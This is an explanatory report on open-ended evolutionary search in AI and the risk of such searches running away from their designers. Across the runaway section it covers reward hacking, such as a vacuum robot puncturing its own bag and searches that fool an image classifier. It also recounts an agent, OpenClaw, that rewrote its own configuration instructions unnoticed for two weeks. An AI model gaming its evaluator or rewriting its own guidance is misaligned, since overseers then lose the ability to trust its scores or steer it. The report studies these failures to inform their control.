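# Open-ended evolutionary search in AI and how to keep its optimisation under control

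## What open-ended search is, and what it means for it to run away

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods meant to keep producing new and learnable things, such as programs, robot behaviours, puzzles or designs, with no final goal that would end the search. Most of these methods are evolutionary, meaning that they copy existing candidates with changes, test the copies, and breed from some of them. The idea developed in artificial life, a field where researchers try to recreate aspects of living systems in software, hardware or chemistry. Machine-learning researchers have since taken it up, lately using large language models to generate much of the new material. Open-ended search is attractive because nobody needs to know beforehand what it will find, but this also makes it hard to control, since designers who cannot foresee the results have to steer it indirectly.

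### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm can be used to get a simulated two-legged robot to walk. It starts with a population, say a hundred control programs with random settings, nearly all of which make the robot fall over. The variation step then makes new candidates from old ones. It may change a few numbers at random, splice two parents together or, in newer systems, have a language model edit the code. An evaluator runs each new candidate and scores it, perhaps by the distance the robot covers before it falls. Selection uses the scores to decide which candidates survive and become parents, and the loop starts again. Selection pressure is how strongly the scores affect that decision. A poor walker still has a fair chance of becoming a parent when the pressure is weak, but only the few best candidates do when it is strong. A candidate's lineage is the chain of ancestors that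 leads to it.

Many systems also keep an archive of earlier candidates from which the search may breed later, because a candidate with a poor score can still be the ancestor of something good. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, imagine a search for fast walkers that produces a precursor to wings. The precursor doesn't improve walking speed, so a conventional algorithm discards it.

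The score in this example is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. Distance before falling is easy to measure, but a robot can also cover some distance by throwing itself forward.

### Directed and open-ended search

The same loop can be used for directed search or open-ended search. In directed search, the designers write down one objective and optimise until the search meets it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) classes most of modern machine learning as directed search. It contrasts this with open-ended search, where the designers set up conditions from which they hope complexity will emerge among many different products.

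Conventional evolutionary algorithms are directed searches. Stanley, Lehman and Soros write that most run for a couple of days and then either converge on a solution or get stuck. This happens because strong selection fills the population with near-copies of the current best candidate, and combining near-copies produces nothing new. That leaves random mutation as the only source of variation, and the search becomes little better than blind trial and error.

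Biological evolution did not stop like this, so the field takes it as the model. Stanley and colleagues describe life on Earth as "a single run of a single algorithm that invented all of nature". Evolution had no target beyond survival and reproduction, and its solutions kept creating new problems to solve. Trees, for example, were one solution to the problem of staying alive, and they made giraffes possible. By contrast, there are only so many interesting ways to walk, so a search for robot gaits will run out of them however well it preserves variety. Rasmussen and Sibani draw a similar distinction between optimisation and expansion, as reported in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019). They contrast exploration in machine learning, which moves within a space of fixed size, with evolutionary expansion, which enlarges the space.

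Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that open-ended search may be harder to make safe than directed search, because the incentive that drives it is less closely tied to what the experimenter hopes for. In directed search, the incentive is nearly always a translation of the hope, as when someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, it is closer to a guess about which pressures will produce something worth having, among many other things. Evolution is the extreme case, since the pressures to survive and reproduce produced intelligence without specifying anything about it. The argument rests on the structure of the problem and not on experiments, though it is hard to see how a looser link between incentive and hope could make control easier.

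### From Tierra to machine learning

Lindgren used the phrase "open-ended evolution" in 1991, according to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024). At about the same time, the biologist Thomas Ray made the idea concrete with Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", held about 60,000 machine instructions in most runs. As Ray recounts in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, each run began with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Processor time stood in for energy, and memory for living space. The system flipped bits at random, roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some offspring differed from their parents. When the soup was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, generally the old and error-prone ones first.

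In Tierra, programs that copied themselves well left more copies. This was the only selection, and there was no evaluator in the usual sense. Parasites typically appeared within a few million executed instructions. One was only 45 instructions long and had no copying routine, so it reproduced by running a neighbour's. Later, programs evolved that captured the parasites' processor time for their own reproduction, followed by programs that could only reproduce in groups, and then cheats that exploited the groups. Ray had not written any of these behaviours into the ancestor program.

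Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown followed in 1993 with Avida, a similar platform that evolutionary biologists still use. As other artificial worlds appeared, researchers asked how to tell whether any of them was truly open-ended. Mark Bedau had proposed a set of "activity statistics" in 1992, and one world, Alastair Channon's Geb, met their highest standard. But as Stanley and colleagues point out, these worlds were visibly far from nature. Creatures learned to chase one another, and little else of interest happened.

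That 2017 essay urged machine-learning researchers to take up the problem, which it said almost nobody outside artificial life had heard of. It argued that those who dismissed evolutionary algorithms as weak optimisers had missed the point, because evolution is remarkable for what it invented, not for how efficiently it optimises. It also highlighted novelty search, which rewards candidates for differing from earlier ones and so doesn't need a simulated world of creatures. By 2020, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described open-ended search as an active interest within machine learning and were asking whether anyone could control it.

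### Novelty and learnability

Much of the recent work uses a definition from a group at Google DeepMind. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable.

To put this in symbols, let the system produce artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. The observer, who may be a person or a program, studies the first t of them and tries to predict a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for the average over any randomness in the system. The system shows novelty if

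for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and however hard an artifact is to predict, a harder one comes later. The system is learnable if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In an open-ended search, an observer who has seen more of the history can better predict any given later artifact. One of the paper's examples is a student who follows the papers of a research laboratory. Maxwell's equations would surprise someone who knows only Newton's mechanics, and quantum mechanics would surprise them more, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict.

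A television example shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. Suppose the television displays random noise. The exact dots are always unpredictable, but once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The display is therefore not novel. Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary source of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but watching the earlier sources does not help the observer predict the next one, so the display is not learnable.

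*TerraLingua* (2026) simulated a society of language-model agents that leave written artifacts for one another. Two variants of the world had higher rates of novelty than the standard version, but their artifacts were simpler, scoring 0.63 and 0.60 on a combined measure of textual complexity, compared with 0.68 for the standard version. Later artifacts also built little on earlier ones, so the extra novelty was mostly noise.

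Whether a system is open-ended under this definition depends on the observer and the time span. A stream of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't understand them, or for a superintelligent alien, which already knows them. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks drawn from some 25 billion variants in a simulated world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended over a month, but not over longer periods.

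AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is harder to classify. They count it as open-ended for human players, who learn from its moves and still meet new ones that beat them. Yet by the earlier distinction it is a directed search, because it has one stated objective, to win. The conflict is reduced by the fact that the program trains against itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does and there is no obvious point at which it has finally won. But the earlier distinction still depends on what the designers ask for, whereas theirs depends on what the search produces.

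Taken literally, the learnability condition fails if a single extra artifact does not improve a prediction. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which such failures only have to be unlikely. Under their definition, a system whose artifacts outgrow human understanding stops being open-ended for humans, because they can no longer learn from it. The definition does not require the artifacts to be useful or safe. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Position* and conclude that unpredictability is part of what open-endedness means, so whatever overseers know today, less predictable artifacts are still to come.

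There are many rival definitions of open-endedness. In the collection by Soros and colleagues, Bedau's definition (1998) requires significantly new adaptive responses to significantly new challenges, without end, and Taylor's (1999) requires components that keep evolving new forms instead of stopping at some optimal or stable state. Sigaud and colleagues (2023) require only that, after any moment, the process will again generate something the observer finds new. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) replaces novelty with complexity, requiring that for every time there is a later time at which the system is more complex by some chosen measure. Packard and colleagues doubt that any single test is enough and list several kinds of open-endedness, including evolution that improves the capacity to evolve.

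In the newest proposal, *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much information about its surroundings an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. A choice among a fixed number of slot machines is not open-ended, because identifying the best of n machines takes at most log n units of information, and after that there is nothing useful left to learn. The objection seems right, but their definition needs a reward and so far covers only simplified choice problems of this kind. Where designers have no trustworthy score, it is of little help, and novelty and learnability remain more usable.

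### Three senses of running away

An open-ended search runs away when it keeps optimising past the point where this serves its purpose and its operators no longer steer it. Continuing indefinitely does not by itself make it a runaway, because an open-ended search has no end by design. Three things can go wrong, a division original to this report, and it helps to keep them separate because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

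A search can raise its score without getting closer to what the score is meant to measure. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dirt it collects. At first, collecting more dirt makes the floor cleaner. Then the search finds a robot that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt repeatedly. The score keeps rising but the floor gets no cleaner, and a designer who watches only the score thinks the robot is succeeding. Scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

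Growth in size, resource use or speed can also feed on itself, even when the score measures exactly what the designers asked for. In Tierra, for example, Ray could make each program's share of processor time proportional to its length raised to some power. With a power of one, a program twice as long gets twice the time, which is about what it needs to copy twice as many instructions, so length brings no advantage. With a higher power, long programs get more time than their length requires and reproduce faster. Their descendants start out long, and the longest of those reproduce fastest in turn. In most runs with a higher power, lengths levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run, without any cheating, programs grew from an ancestor of 80 instructions to more than 23,000, long enough for a single program to fill over a third of the memory that Ray usually provided.

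The remaining sense is that selection passes from the designers to the system. Ray wanted this because he thought that selection by criteria fixed in advance could never be as creative as nature, since the organisms could not "invent their own fitness functions", as they could in Tierra. Once the 45-instruction parasites had appeared, the programs that flourished were often 79-instruction ones that resisted them, and these dominated for long periods until a 51-instruction parasite got past the resistance. Ray had never made resistance to parasites a criterion for selection; it became one because of the other programs living in the soup. He could reset the power that favoured length, but no setting governed resistance, and to change that he would have had to alter the rules of the world and wait to see what evolved. He could still stop the machine, and the programs could not run anywhere else.

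A present-day agent can take over its own guidance without a population of variants, or any breeding or selection among them. Sheth and colleagues give a second-hand account of OpenClaw, a software agent that acts on its user's behalf, setting up a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The agent had begun to write the text that was supposed to steer it. Self-modifying agents, which edit the code they run on, normally work this way.

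## Selecting for novelty and diversity instead of a single goal

One way to keep a search from exploiting its score is to stop selecting on the score. Researchers originally tried this because, on some problems, a search that follows its score never reaches the goal. That work produced two families of methods that are still in use, novelty search and quality diversity. Researchers can also use them to see how much of the control problem goes away without a single objective.

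### Deception and premature convergence

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips tighter when the wearer tries the most direct way out, which is to pull. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which would lower a score based on how far they had come out.

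The walking robot has the same problem. Among the first random controllers, the one that moves the robot farthest is usually the one that makes it fall farthest. A controller that swings the legs back and forth has the beginnings of a gait, but it scores worse if it topples the robot on the spot, so selection removes it. Near-copies of the highest-scoring controller then take over the population, which researchers call premature convergence. No small change to that controller makes the robot walk, so running the search for longer lengthens the fall slightly at most.

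Older remedies are meant to keep the population varied. Fitness sharing, for example, lowers the scores of candidates that have many similar neighbours, so that some candidates survive elsewhere. This slows convergence, but the score is still the measure of progress. Designers can also lead the search through a series of easier tasks if they already know the intermediate steps, but on an ambitious problem they usually don't.

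### Novelty search

In 2008, Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search, which has no objective. It selects candidates to reproduce based on how differently they behave from earlier candidates, whether or not the behaviour is useful.

The designers begin by choosing a descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze it might be the point where the robot stopped. The program runs each new candidate, records its descriptor, and measures how far that lies from the descriptors of the current population and of an archive of past candidates. The novelty of candidate x is its average distance to the k nearest of these:

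ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour, and the designers set k by experiment. The most novel candidates become parents. Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a fixed threshold also enters the archive.

Suppose the archive holds three robots that stopped at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and a new robot stops at (3,4). Its distances from them are 5, √20 ≈ 4.47 and √18 ≈ 4.24. With k = 2, only the two nearest count, so its novelty is (4.24 + 4.47)/2 ≈ 4.36. If that is above the threshold, the robot joins the archive, and later robots that stop near it score lower. For example, a robot that stops at (3,5) would have scored about 5.19 against the original three, but now scores (1 + 5)/2 = 3 because the robot at (3,4) is only one unit away.

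In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) use small worked examples to show that a key effect of the archive is to offset lopsided exploration. Exploration becomes lopsided when the distance measure suits the behaviours badly, or when equal changes to a program produce very unequal changes in what it does. They find the usual explanation, that the archive keeps the search from going back over old ground, incomplete because an archive can also make a search return to places it has left, which is often useful.

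Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search can find something worth having, even though the number of possible control programs is practically endless, because a task allows far fewer behaviours than programs. Countless programs drive the robot into the same corner, which counts as one behaviour under the descriptor. Simple behaviours also run out. Once the archive holds several ways of falling over, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do something new. Their experiments used NEAT, a method that starts with small neural networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations, so that simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

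### The maze experiments

To test the idea, Lehman and Stanley built two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. A neural network steered a simulated robot with six distance sensors and a crude compass for the goal's direction. One version of NEAT scored each robot by how near it finished to the goal. Another scored it by how far its finishing point was from those of other robots, and a control version assigned random scores. All other settings were the same, and each run lasted up to 250,000 evaluations. A third maze was the harder of these two with two outer walls removed, so robots could drive off into empty space.

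| Maze | Novelty search | Distance to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

Following the score worked on the medium maze, but it took 56,334 evaluations on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. On the hard maze, where a robot has to pass through regions of much lower score to reach the goal, following the score succeeded only three times (four in a later passage of the paper), no better than picking parents at random. NEAT already includes fitness sharing, so ordinary diversity maintenance was not enough.

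The important failure is in the open maze, where a robot can leave and always stop somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. In the closed maze, the outer walls limited where the robot could go, and this explains some of the success that people might credit to novelty.

Further runs on the enclosed hard maze tested other descriptors. Recording the robot's position 200 times, which makes a descriptor of 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search, and neither did most coarse descriptors. When the program recorded only which of 16 squares the robot finished in, the search took about three times as long but still solved the maze. Describing a robot by its distance from the goal worked much worse, with 11 successes in 40 runs, because robots on opposite sides of the maze then looked identical and the search lost the intermediate steps. The amount of information in a descriptor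 seems to matter less than whether it distinguishes the behaviours that lead towards a solution. This qualifies the claim that novelty search ignores the goal, because designers who describe a robot by where it stops have already built in the assumption that location matters.

The method also worked on a harder problem, a simulated biped that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. The descriptor was the robot's position at each second. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for a search that rewarded distance, and its best walker covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8. Its networks were also smaller, averaging about 88 connections instead of 273. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, since it does not tend to perfect a solution once it has found one.

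Mazes of this kind remain a standard test. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) runs several maze tasks together, with different starts, targets or layouts, but still describes each robot by its final position. Much of the evidence for pure novelty search therefore comes from small, enclosed environments that suit the method.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search doesn't distinguish a good walk from a clumsy one that ends in the same place. Quality diversity methods also select for performance, but candidates compete only with others like them. The first such method, novelty search with local competition, compared each candidate's performance with that of its 15 nearest neighbours. Its inventors remarked that without this restriction, butterflies and bacteria would have to compete with bears on speed.

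MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, does the same thing more simply and became the standard method. The user picks a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few descriptors, such as its height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into ranges produces a grid, with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on. The program places some random robots in the cells that match them. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, copies the robot there with changes, and tests the copy to find its speed and its cell. If that cell is empty, the program puts the copy there. If the cell is filled, the program replaces the robot there only if the copy is faster, and otherwise discards the copy.

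In an invented example, a run on a grid of four cells starts with two robots. Robot A is short and light and moves at 30 centimetres a second, while robot B is tall and heavy and moves at 10.

| Parent | Offspring | Cell | Speed (cm/s) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | short, heavy | 20 | cell empty, C enters |
| B | D | tall, heavy | 15 | D replaces B |
| A | E | short, light | 25 | slower than A, discarded |
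| D | F | tall, light | 40 | cell empty, F enters |
| F | G | short, light | 50 | G replaces A |

E was faster than both C and D, but the program discarded it because it had to beat A and did not. G, the fastest robot at the end, descends through D and F from B, the slowest robot in the run. A search that bred only from the fastest would have dropped B at the start.

Mouret and Clune used MAP-Elites to evolve small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. Their descriptors were how much wiring a network used and how modular it was. Most of the networks in the final grid had parents in nearby cells, but when they traced four lineages back to the beginning, these often ran through many regions of the grid. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells, with better networks, than novelty search with local competition, random sampling or a conventional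 evolutionary algorithm. Its single best network was also better, even though the conventional algorithm searched only for the best network. Mouret and Clune released these results as preliminary, and they could not explain why random sampling filled more cells than novelty search with local competition.

### Robots that recover from damage

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) made quality diversity widely known and reached the cover of *Nature*. It used a six-legged robot whose gait depended on 36 settings. The descriptor was the share of time that each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values per leg, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The search, run in simulation, filled about 13,000 of them, each with the fastest gait it had found for that cell.

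When the real robot was damaged, it used the grid as a stock of gaits to try. Without needing to be told what was broken, it tested the most promising gait and measured its speed. A statistical model used the result to revise the predictions for that gait and similar ones, so if a gait failed because it relied on a missing leg, the predictions also fell for others that relied on that leg. The robot repeated this until it found a gait that ran at more than 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any other.

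Across four kinds of damage, including one or two missing legs, the robot recovered in a median of about one minute and eight trials. A standard hand-designed gait slowed to roughly 0.04 metres a second on the damaged robot, while the gaits the robot found reached 0.17 to 0.24. The same kind of trial-and-error learning without the grid, working directly on the 36 settings, found no working gait. A single best gait would have been little use here, since nobody knew beforehand which leg would fail.

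### Where these searches run out

A grid has a fixed number of cells, and some can never be filled, because no robot has that height and weight or because the search never reaches them. Once the rest hold good solutions, the search has little left to find. Working on a fixed problem also limits what it can find. Stanley and colleagues expected both novelty search and quality diversity to run out of interesting results within days of starting, though a search can go on generating jittery variants of a gait or route almost for ever.

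*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of the grid's limits by removing it. A grid needs boundaries fixed in advance, wastes cells on impossible combinations and becomes unmanageable with many descriptors. The paper's method instead scores each candidate by its average distance to the k nearest candidates that outperform it. In the earlier example, if only the robot at (0,0) outperforms the robot at (3,4), the robot at (3,4) scores 5. If no robot outperforms it, its score is infinite and it is sure to survive. A candidate therefore survives by performing well or by differing from everything that performs better.

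Over ten runs per task, this method beat MAP-Elites on a simulated walker and on a four-legged robot among obstacles, two tasks where many cells are unreachable. It only matched MAP-Elites when the four-legged robot moved on open ground, a task that suits a grid well. The method therefore makes better use of the places in its population, but the population size and the task are still fixed.

An archive can keep growing without becoming more diverse. *QD-Rec* (2026) evolves recommendations and admits a new entry when a language model judges it different from its nearest neighbours in the archive. The archive grew throughout the runs, but its diversity, measured as the average distance between entries, changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. The likely reason, according to *QD-Rec*, is that new entries differed from their neighbours but fell inside the region the archive already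 covered. An operator who tracked only the archive's size would have thought the search was still reaching new regions.

Novelty search has the opposite problem in an unbounded space, as the open maze showed. Mouret and Clune note that it does badly in very large behaviour spaces, though the 400-number descriptor suggests that size alone isn't the cause. A more likely cause is that there are many easy ways to be different. One remedy is to reward performance as well, as quality diversity does. Another is a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet to reproduce.

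### Who chooses the descriptors

All these methods depend on someone's choice of what counts as different. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the diversity novelty search achieves therefore rests on the beliefs of the person who supplies the function that describes behaviour. The choice is also hard to make. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) says the main difficulty in designing such a search is finding a success condition, a performance measure and a descriptor that together yield a large and varied archive. It tries to reduce the expert's work by sampling many combinations automatically.

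How much the choice of descriptors matters depends on the task. When Cully and colleagues replaced leg contact with six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63, their damaged robot recovered about as well. But any reasonable way of spreading out gaits will probably include some that spare a given leg. In the maze, describing robots by their distance from the goal made the search noticeably worse.

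Several groups have the program learn the descriptors. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) does this so that designers no longer have to tailor them to each problem. In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) measure how often a controller visits each situation and takes each action there. They convert these frequencies into a list of numbers, so that controllers that behave similarly get similar lists, and keep the few dimensions along which controllers differ most. They prove that distances between the lists approach a standard statistical distance between the frequencies as the lists grow longer and the program observes more behaviour. In simulated control tasks, the method found varied controllers without hand-made descriptors.

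Learning the descriptors used to measure diversity, instead of writing them by hand, shifts the designer's choice to the training data and learning method. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), on evolving sounds, notes that hand-made descriptors may miss important relationships, while descriptors taken from a trained classifier can inherit the biases of its training data. Methods that learn without labels avoid that bias, but they prioritise the features that vary most in the data, which may not be the ones the designer considers important.

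### Many proxies in place of one

Dropping the single objective weakens one cause of runaway optimisation. Pure novelty search has no performance score to inflate, and in quality diversity a high-scoring candidate can't displace every other kind from the archive. But both methods still select on proxies. The descriptor is a proxy for the differences the designers care about, and quality diversity adds a proxy for performance in every cell.

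The six-legged robot is a harmless example of designers misreading a descriptor. The descriptor measured contact between the robot's feet and the ground, but the team took it to measure whether the robot used its legs. One cell of the grid called for a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that the team expected this cell to stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that had flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

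When every cell relies on the same evaluator, a flaw in that evaluator can corrupt the scores in all of them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran MAP-Elites with one cell for each of the 1,000 kinds of object that an image classifier could name, and used the classifier's confidence as the score. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88 per cent, and the classifier was almost certain about many images that people could not recognise. The image for "starfish", for example, had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish but did not show a starfish. The images varied widely because each class had different features to exploit, so the search found many different ways to fool the same classifier. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers retrained the classifier to reject the false images, but even after many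 rounds the search still produced new ones that fooled it.

Luck can also fill an archive, even when the score measures the right thing. Each cell keeps the candidate with the highest recorded score, so a mediocre candidate can hold a cell for a long time after one lucky trial. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) describes how this makes the algorithm select lucky candidates over truly good or different ones. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) measured the effect on groups of robots. The archive held 2,937 solutions with one trial per candidate, 1,957 with five and 1,841 with ten, so about a third of the apparent variety disappeared with more trials. In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), MAP-Elites scored higher overall than one rival method on a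 simulated hopping robot, but its robots performed worse when viewed than their archived scores indicated.

Repeated trials reduce the effect of luck, but they don't fix a score that measures the wrong thing, since the false images would have fooled the classifier every time. Designers need other evidence to guard against a bad score. *DEI* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve "warriors", small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. The score that decides places in the archive changes during the run, so the final evaluation is a held-out test against a fixed set of human-written warriors. Such a test is harder to arrange without a trusted set of examples. *DéjàQ* (2026), for instance, uses MAP-Elites to evolve training questions for a language model, and a question's usefulness depends on what the model can already do.

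Competition within cells limits how far an exploit can spread, but doesn't confine it to one cell. If an exploit works equally well for tall and short robots, its descendants can replace legitimate solutions across the grid. Because parents are chosen at random, every exploit that holds a cell regularly gets a chance to reproduce. The grid does make exploits easier to notice, since people can check it for cells that ought to be empty. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, suggests deliberately running such searches to expose the varied weaknesses of a trained system before anyone relies on it. He also leaves open whether safety methods designed for systems that optimise an explicit objective would work on a search that diverges.

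That question is more pressing when the program learns its own descriptors. When designers choose descriptors such as height and weight, they decide which differences qualify a candidate for the archive. But if the program keeps relearning its descriptors from the candidates it has produced, those candidates help determine which later ones count as different. Part of the selection then passes from the designers to the system, even though nobody has given it an objective to exploit.

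## Evolving the problems along with the solutions

Novelty search and quality diversity eventually stop finding anything new, partly because the task never changes. An opponent that also learns keeps the task challenging for longer, but two programs that play each other at Go only need to get better at Go. Several groups have therefore built systems that invent tasks while they solve them. The designers of such a system choose the rule for deciding which new tasks to keep, rather than the tasks themselves, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

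### Mazes and maze solvers

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that steer through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one of the current mazes, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Both rules are minimal criteria, so a network that solves ten mazes has no advantage over one that solves a single maze.

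When a mutation adds a wall to a maze, the new maze can reproduce only if some network can still solve it. Networks can then also qualify to reproduce by solving the new maze. In a single run, this method produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes, along with networks that solved them. It needs no archive or descriptor, so nobody has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) point out weaknesses in this approach in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Nothing pushes a network to get better at a maze it already solves. The criterion also throws away any maze that no current network can solve, even if one of them could learn it with a little practice, so difficulty can increase only by drift. A lot therefore depends on how strict the criterion is. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) say in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts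 Open-Ended Evolution* that earlier research had largely neglected this factor. Designers could also write a safety requirement into the criterion.

### How POET works

POET adds training to this scheme. Its tasks are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls the walker. A run begins with flat ground and a random network. The agent earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the agent reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

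The program then repeats four steps:

1. At intervals, it makes new courses by mutating existing ones, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. Only courses whose agents score at least 200 can have offspring.
2. It tries out each new course with a copy of the parent course's agent. A score below 50 means that the course is too hard for now, and a score above 300 means that it is too easy. The program discards both kinds and gives priority to the most novel of the rest. When the list of active courses is full, the oldest ones drop out.
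3. It trains every agent on its own course. To do this it tests 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts the network's settings towards the versions that scored well.
4. At intervals, it tries each agent on the other courses. If a visiting agent beats the resident one, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

The last step can produce improvements that nobody would have planned. In one run, the agent on the flat course learned to move along in a crouch. At iteration 400, the program created an offspring of that course with small stumps, where the crouching agent kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the program copied this agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the croucher. After 3,000 iterations, the upright agent scored 349 on flat ground, compared with 309 for a croucher that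 trained there without transfers.

### Training directly on the hardest courses

To test whether POET's indirect route was necessary, Wang's team used the same training method to train new agents from scratch on courses that POET had invented and solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, all far below the 230 needed. The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

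The team also tried training an agent on a series of courses, each slightly harder than the last, from flat ground up to the target course. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty classes, but not for the other two. POET solved no course in the hardest class when the team switched off transfers between courses.

The comparison favours POET. The team picked the targets from courses POET had already solved, and POET offers no way to request a particular course. The step-by-step method also got only as much computation as POET had spent on the target's direct line of ancestors, excluding the side branches POET was training at the same time. POET therefore reached courses simpler methods could not reach on that budget, but it may not be the most computationally efficient way to solve any given one.

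### Counting new challenges

The original POET had only a few kinds of obstacle, and it measured novelty by the same hand-picked numbers that described them, such as stump height. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed both. A small evolving network now sets the height of the ground at each horizontal position, so in principle it can produce any landscape. Novelty depends on how a course ranks the agents. Every agent, including those from retired courses, attempts the course, and the program turns their scores into ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the distance between their lists of ranks.

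Suppose a fast walker, a slower walker, and an agent that walks with one leg raised finish in that order on flat ground, which gives the list (0.5, 0, −0.5). On a course with high stumps, the raised leg becomes an advantage and the order reverses, giving (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the lists is √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so the stumps count as a new kind of challenge. A course that looks different but leaves the order unchanged is at distance 0 from the flat one.

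This removes the need for a hand-made descriptor, but on the original obstacle courses it needed about 82 per cent more computation to match the hand-made measure. As with learned descriptors, what the search produces now helps determine what counts as new.

To measure whether the search was still producing new problems, the team proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course adds to the count if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the run's past and current agents, and if the system eventually solved it. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, when the system had used up its few obstacle types. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, although it rose a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses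 that take longer to learn. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, because this walker can physically cross only so many obstacle courses.

### Learnable but not worth learning

A task can be new and learnable but still pointless. If an agent can kick a ball into a goal, moving the goal slightly creates a new task that it can soon learn, and the goal can then be moved again. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that rearranges silverware for ever. Many systems choose tasks by learning progress, favouring those on which the agent's success rate is changing. This rules out tasks that are too easy or impossible, but not pointless tasks that the agent can still learn.

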